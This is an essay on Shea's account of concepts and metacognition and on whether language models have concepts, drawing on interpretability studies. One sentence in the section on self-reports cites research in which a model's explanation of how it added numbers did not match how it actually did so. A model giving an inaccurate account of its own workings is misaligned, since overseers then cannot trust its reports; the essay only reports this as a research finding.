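Shea holds that when people think something through, they keep track of how it is going. Psychologists call this metacognition and divide it into monitoring, which is registering something about a mental process, and control, which is using that information to guide what one does next. What a person registers may be an explicit belief or a feeling, such as having a name on the tip of the tongue, which is a fairly good sign that they will remember it. Shea suggests that concepts make explicit beliefs about one's own thinking possible because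 concepts can represent anything, including thoughts. In the populations that psychologists usually study, children learn to think about other people's beliefs at three or four, and they can then apply the same concepts to themselves. It is still an open question whether people have a single general ability to monitor their thinking or several narrower ones.

The evidence is strongest for monitoring the accuracy of information. People feel more or less certain of what they remember, which affects whether they rely on it. Their confidence is moderately related to whether they are right. According to a 2015 review by Schwarz that Shea cites, people judge whether something is true by the evidence for it, its fit with their other beliefs, the credibility of its source and whether others agree. They are also more confident when an answer comes easily, which can mislead them.

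Shea (2019), in *Concept-Metacognition*, compares concepts to physical tools and asks whether people sense that some are more dependable than others. He and his colleagues later asked people to rate a wide range of concepts. People largely agreed about how much they learn about a thing from knowing that a concept applies to it, and how safely they can assume that what is true of one example is true of others. They gave higher ratings to more specific concepts, placing spaniel above dog and dog above mammal. They also agreed about which concepts they understood well, and preferred to base inferences on those. Shea concludes that people store, along with a concept, information about how far to trust it.

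This agreement does not show that the ratings are accurate, since people could share the same illusions, or that people assess their concepts unprompted. The preference for well-understood concepts is better evidence that such assessments influence thinking. The researchers found signs that people hold explicit beliefs about their concepts, but none that using a concept produces a feeling of how dependable it is, although Shea says their search was not exhaustive.

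Other experiments concern conclusions that people reach by reasoning. From "all birds have wings" and "crows have wings", many people say it follows that crows are birds. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would show that bats are birds. People who accept it tend to be less confident than when a conclusion does follow, and measurements of their skin show signs of arousal. People are also more likely to stop and check a conclusion when it feels less right. These findings are good evidence that people both monitor and control their reasoning.

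Shea also hypothesises that patterns of inference have their own feeling of reliability, which changes with experience. For example, philosophers who have learned that assuming a set for every property leads to contradictions may still be inclined to make the assumption, but they hesitate. Such a feeling could also explain how reflection changes automatic habits. If someone realises that they draw sexist conclusions from the concept woman, reflecting on this once is unlikely to remove the habit, but it might make the inference feel less reliable and so make them more cautious. Shea even suggests that the feeling can justify relying on an inference, provided that the feeling is a rough guide to reliability.

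Shea's main argument is that the feeling of reliability would explain the difference between inferring one thought from another and merely being prompted to think it. In an example by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, an anxious, depressive person goes from "I'm having so much fun" to "there's so much suffering in the world". The first thought prompts the second, but the person has no sense that the second follows. According to Shea, this transition lacks the feeling that accompanies ordinary inferences. Another possible explanation is that the person simply notices that having fun is no evidence of suffering. To support Shea's hypothesis, an experiment would have to show that confidence in a pattern of inference changes with experience even when the plausibility of its conclusions stays the same.

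Finally, Shea proposes that people monitor the coherence of everything they are considering together in the cognitive playground. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people are more confident in answers they give consistently. In his model, confidence depends on how well the pieces of information that come to mind agree. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that people constantly test their judgements for consistency, for instance by comparing what a thing looks like with what it sounds like. In her view, they also become less inclined to apply a concept in ways that produce contradictions. Shea says he knows of no tests of this last effect.

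Shea is extrapolating here too. Koriat's findings concern confidence in particular answers, whereas a suppositional scenario may combine beliefs with images, feelings and expected movements. A person could feel unsure of an answer because a few memories conflict, without assessing a whole scenario. The findings also do not depend on concepts being labels, so someone who holds a rival theory could accept them all.

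Even if people monitor coherence, this helps them only to a limited extent with the frame problem. A conflict between two considerations can prompt someone to think again, but only if both come to mind. In Koriat's model, people who take longer and consider more information tend to find less agreement in it and become less confident. Someone who has not thought of palm oil may therefore feel more confident about breakfast than someone who has.

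## Whether language models have concepts in Shea's sense

Shea ends his book by calling conceptual thinking the engine of distinctively human cognition. He grants that its ingredients exist elsewhere: computers reason logically, neural networks acquire trained responses, and some animals plan ahead. But he thinks only people, at least for now, can combine general-purpose reasoning with special-purpose systems. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a test case for this claim because they learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, yet can discuss almost anything.

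### Three answers

In *Distinctively Human*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher denies that systems like ChatGPT have a concept of lavender, even though they give helpful advice on whether to plant it by the front door. A person considering that question can picture the lavender there and imagine the hum of the bees. These systems cannot see, smell or pick lavender, so they cannot simulate doing so either. Fisher adds that they seem to have no long-term memory for facts about lavender. They produce a probable continuation of each prompt from scratch, and the result expresses facts only because people's writing does. They therefore fail the plug-and-play test. Fisher leaves open whether they share people's ability to reason abstractly.

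The point about memory is the weaker one. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) explains that a trained network stores much information implicitly, in its dispositions to move from one representation to another. He thinks people's special-purpose systems do the same. So a model can produce an answer from scratch and still be drawing on stored knowledge.

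In his reply, Shea agrees that language models cannot simulate as people do, but he does not conclude that they lack concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. One would require everything in his account of human thinking, including working memory, the cognitive playground and metacognition. Another might require only general-purpose combination, and would then cover young children, computers and perhaps some animals. Shea does not argue for either, preferring to say which features a system has and what those features explain. However "concept" is defined, he thinks the deep difference is that chatbots do not think in the hybrid way that people do.

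In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) favour a conceptual-role view, in which a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other internal states. A system could therefore capture much of what "lavender" means without any contact with the plant. They add that we can determine what a model means only by examining its internal states, not from its architecture, training data or training goal. This counts against Fisher's strategy of inferring what models lack from a general description of how they work. But it doesn't undermine Fisher's main point, since a representation could mean lavender and still give no access to a smell.

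### What a model can learn from text

If the conceptual-role view is right, the relations among a model's internal states should resemble those among people's concepts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a reverse-dictionary task in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave a model examples of descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded its answer and its internal activity. The main model they tested, Llama 3 70B, gave the exact word 79.5 per cent of the time after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24.

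The model did more than copy its examples. When the only example paired the description being tested with a meaningless label, the model repeated the label. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

The researchers then measured how close concepts were to each other in the model's internal activity and compared the results with human judgements. Closeness correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older word embedding. The resulting arrangement put 91 per cent of objects in the categories that people had chosen. For the category and feature pairs that Grand and colleagues had used, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.47 in their study. Across 67 models, those whose arrangement was closest to Llama's tended to do best on other tests of language and reasoning.

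The match was poorer when people had chosen the odd one out of three pictures. The model agreed with them 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and people disagreed among themselves enough to limit the best possible score to about 68 per cent. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour. Blind people obviously have concepts, so the gap shows what text conveys badly, not that the model lacks concepts.

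These results support Piantadosi and Hill, but in Shea's terms they concern the store of information, not the labels that people reason with. A model could have a well-organised store and make little use of it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not draw on these representations when they produce ordinary text.

### One representation, many uses

Better evidence of something like a label comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) calculated, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word at some point. They then looked for these patterns midway through the model's processing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is",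 the pattern for "spider" was active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed an unstated step of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

The same pattern could also serve different purposes. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed what the model gave as the country's capital, language and continent. Shea's theory would predict this of a label, which combines with different questions and gives access to different information each time. However, only 76 of 192 replacements worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original pattern was weak, so the model may have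 represented those concepts in some other way.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a division that resembles Shea's contrast between trained responses and deliberate thinking. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest word patterns brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected simpler tasks, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative.

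A set of active concepts is still not a thought. As Gurnee and colleagues say, finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together does not reveal how the model connects them. This is the "man bites dog" problem again. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) investigated it in *A Bag of Concepts?*, using three other models, one from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family. They tested pairs of sentences such as one in which a doctor treats a nurse and one in which a nurse treats a doctor. A simple statistical classifier given all of a model's internal activity correctly identified who had done what about 98 per cent of the time. Given only the word patterns, it was right 57 to 59 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It did slightly better when given a random sample of the activity equal in size to the word patterns.

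So the models represent who does what, but mostly outside the patterns that correspond to words. It is less clear whether they do so in a general-purpose way. If a model represents "the one who acts" in the same way for everyone, a classifier trained on doctors, nurses, teachers and students should also work for drivers and passengers. With new pairs like these, the classifier was right only 59 to 64 per cent of the time when it read the model's activity at the person's name, and it did worse than chance when it read the activity at the end of the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the latter result to the set-up of their test. The models did much better than the classifiers. The larger Gemma model correctly answered 99 per cent of questions about who had done what, so it has some way of using the information that the classifiers missed.

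Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn to work with variables. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes one that learned to track what the variables in a program stood for. It had no built-in symbolic operations, and learned to use its internal activity as a memory with addresses. This is close to how pointers work, and Shea compares labels to pointers. But the network was working with programs, and a language model may not treat lavender or dogs in the same way.

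Shea had allowed for this possibility. He says in his 2021 paper that networks can learn content-general steps, and cites evidence that some components of transformers pick out whichever word is the object of a sentence. He adds that such steps do not require variables, since they can work directly on thoughts about particular things.

As one example of what AI could not do, Shea noted that the image generator DALL-E often got the relations between objects wrong. Current image generators usually get them right. Language models behave as though they can combine almost any concepts, and they probably meet Shea's narrow definition. But researchers have not yet found a single mechanism in them that combines concepts regardless of content.

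### Beyond words

The broad definition also requires special-purpose systems, and it isn't obvious what would count as one in a language model. Shea asks whether a model that had learned from text which colours resemble which would have a special-purpose representation of colour, in which it could run simulations. The errors that Xu and colleagues found suggest that models learn this only partly from text.

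The length of a line is a more unusual candidate. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it tracks the number of characters so that it can break the line in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign of this count in the word patterns while the model was only continuing the text. When they asked the model how long a line was, the count appeared in those patterns and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in those patterns changed the answer to "65". It also changed the answer to a question about the number's first letter from F to S, but it did not move the line breaks.

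Here an automatic process holds information that becomes available for reasoning when a question requires it, which is much of what Shea says concepts achieve in people. This weakens the argument that a system without senses or a body has nothing for its concepts to connect to. But the likeness is incomplete, because Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the model contains clearly separate specialised systems. The model was also measuring a text it had been given, whereas a simulation works out what is or would be the case elsewhere.

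Models can do some processing unrelated to what they are reading and writing. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the pattern for "nine" became active, followed by the one for "seven". This is a sort of offline thinking, but about numbers rather than how a scene would look. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these models rely on word patterns because they can act only by producing words, and that models which generate images might develop a visual counterpart.

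Fisher's argument applies most clearly to systems that handle only text. Many current models also accept pictures, and engineers have connected language models to robots and built other systems that predict how a scene will change after an action. Shea doesn't think any of this is enough by itself. He suspects that the crucial step is combining different kinds of representation into one representation of a situation, and he says that current systems could be close to this or far from it. Researchers could test for it by asking a model whether a chair will fit in a car, altering its internal representation of the chair's shape but not of the word "chair", and seeing whether the answer changes. If it did, the model would be using something like the shopper's simulation.

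### Reports on their own states

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its internal activity, and asked what it noticed. They activated the pattern for "lightning" while the model read the question, and it reported lightning. Similar experiments succeeded in most trials. The model did not mention lightning until the point in its answer where it had to name the thought. Its report therefore depended on its internal state and was not a plausible guess. In another experiment, the pattern for "damn" became active when the model failed to keep a forbidden idea out of its processing.

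Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, regard findings like these as preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once, which inspired the experiments. They note that self-monitoring seems to arise in the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also mention earlier research in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. People also often invent explanations of their own thinking.

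Metacognition in Shea's sense includes judging how far to trust a memory, a concept or an inference, and then acting on that judgement. The experiments do not show that models do this. A model that reports a planted concept has access to what it is representing, but it may not have assessed whether that representation is reliable. To show that it had, researchers would have to find an internal signal of doubt and then show that removing the signal makes the model check its answers less.

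### Long texts and stored memories

Shea's if-then problem concerns systems that would need a separate trained response for every history of inputs. In 2021 he described the language model GPT-3 as working this way, treating a long text as one very long input.

The attention mechanism in transformers makes this description doubtful. It lets a model retrieve representations formed at earlier points in the text. The model selects them by comparing a representation of the information needed now with a representation of the information available at each earlier point. This calculation is the same whatever the text is about, and Shea gives measuring the distance between any two such representations as an example of a content-general computation. Training determines only what counts as a match. If a tree is described early in a story as being in fruit, a model can retrieve this when the story reaches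 the fork in the path, whatever has happened in between, without needing a response for each possible sequence.

However, the search has the drawback that Shea predicted for explicit memories. In the standard design, the model compares each piece of text with itself and every piece before it. For a text of n pieces, this makes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 comparisons each time the model applies the mechanism. A text of 1,000 pieces needs 500,500 comparisons and one of 2,000 pieces needs 2,001,000, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Engineers have found ways to reduce this work. One is to compare each piece with only part of the text, which requires some way of selecting that part.

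The same happens when a system keeps its memories outside the text. Dehaene and Naccache count the lack of a lasting memory for past events among the main differences between Claude and people. Developers often make up for this lack by saving notes and documents that the system can search. If the system retrieves whatever is most similar to the current question, Machery's objection that similarity is not relevance applies. The system can also think of new search terms and try again, which resembles the deliberate techniques Shea describes in people.

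Language models that use long texts and stored memories thus avoid the if-then problem but, as Shea predicted, again face the problem of searching for relevant information. They use trained responses to select explicit memories and then reason from those memories, which is the kind of partial solution he attributes to human thinking. They therefore differ less from people than he suggests. The main difference is that people draw on many specialised systems, each with its own assumptions about what matters.

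Models also use text as a kind of working memory. According to Dehaene and Naccache, Claude's word patterns seem to carry about six coherent ideas at any one point in a text, compared with the three or four items that people can usually keep active. Writing can make up for this limit. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns, Claude's performance on mathematical problems suffered much less if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. This fits Margolis's suggestion that people do some of their thinking through inner speech. The use of text as memory also helps to explain why another of the book's examples is out of date. Shea mentioned GPT-4's difficulties with long narratives, but current systems, which keep notes as they work, often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

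### Unfamiliar problems

Shea says in his book that computers had not yet matched people's flexible planning and their ability to solve new kinds of problem. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures something close to these abilities. It places a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every environment.

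If a model does as well, ready-made responses to familiar situations are unlikely to explain its score, and the book's comparison between people and machines no longer holds for this kind of task. But the score alone does not show how the model reached it. The model might have reasoned in words, used something like a simulation, tried out many actions, or applied general strategies learned from similar games.

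How a language model succeeds matters more to Shea's theory than how well it scores. If it succeeds by combining general reasoning with specialised systems, Shea is right about what makes thinking flexible but wrong to expect such thinking only in people for now. If it succeeds without them, the hybrid he describes may still be how people cope with new problems, but it isn't the only way to do so.
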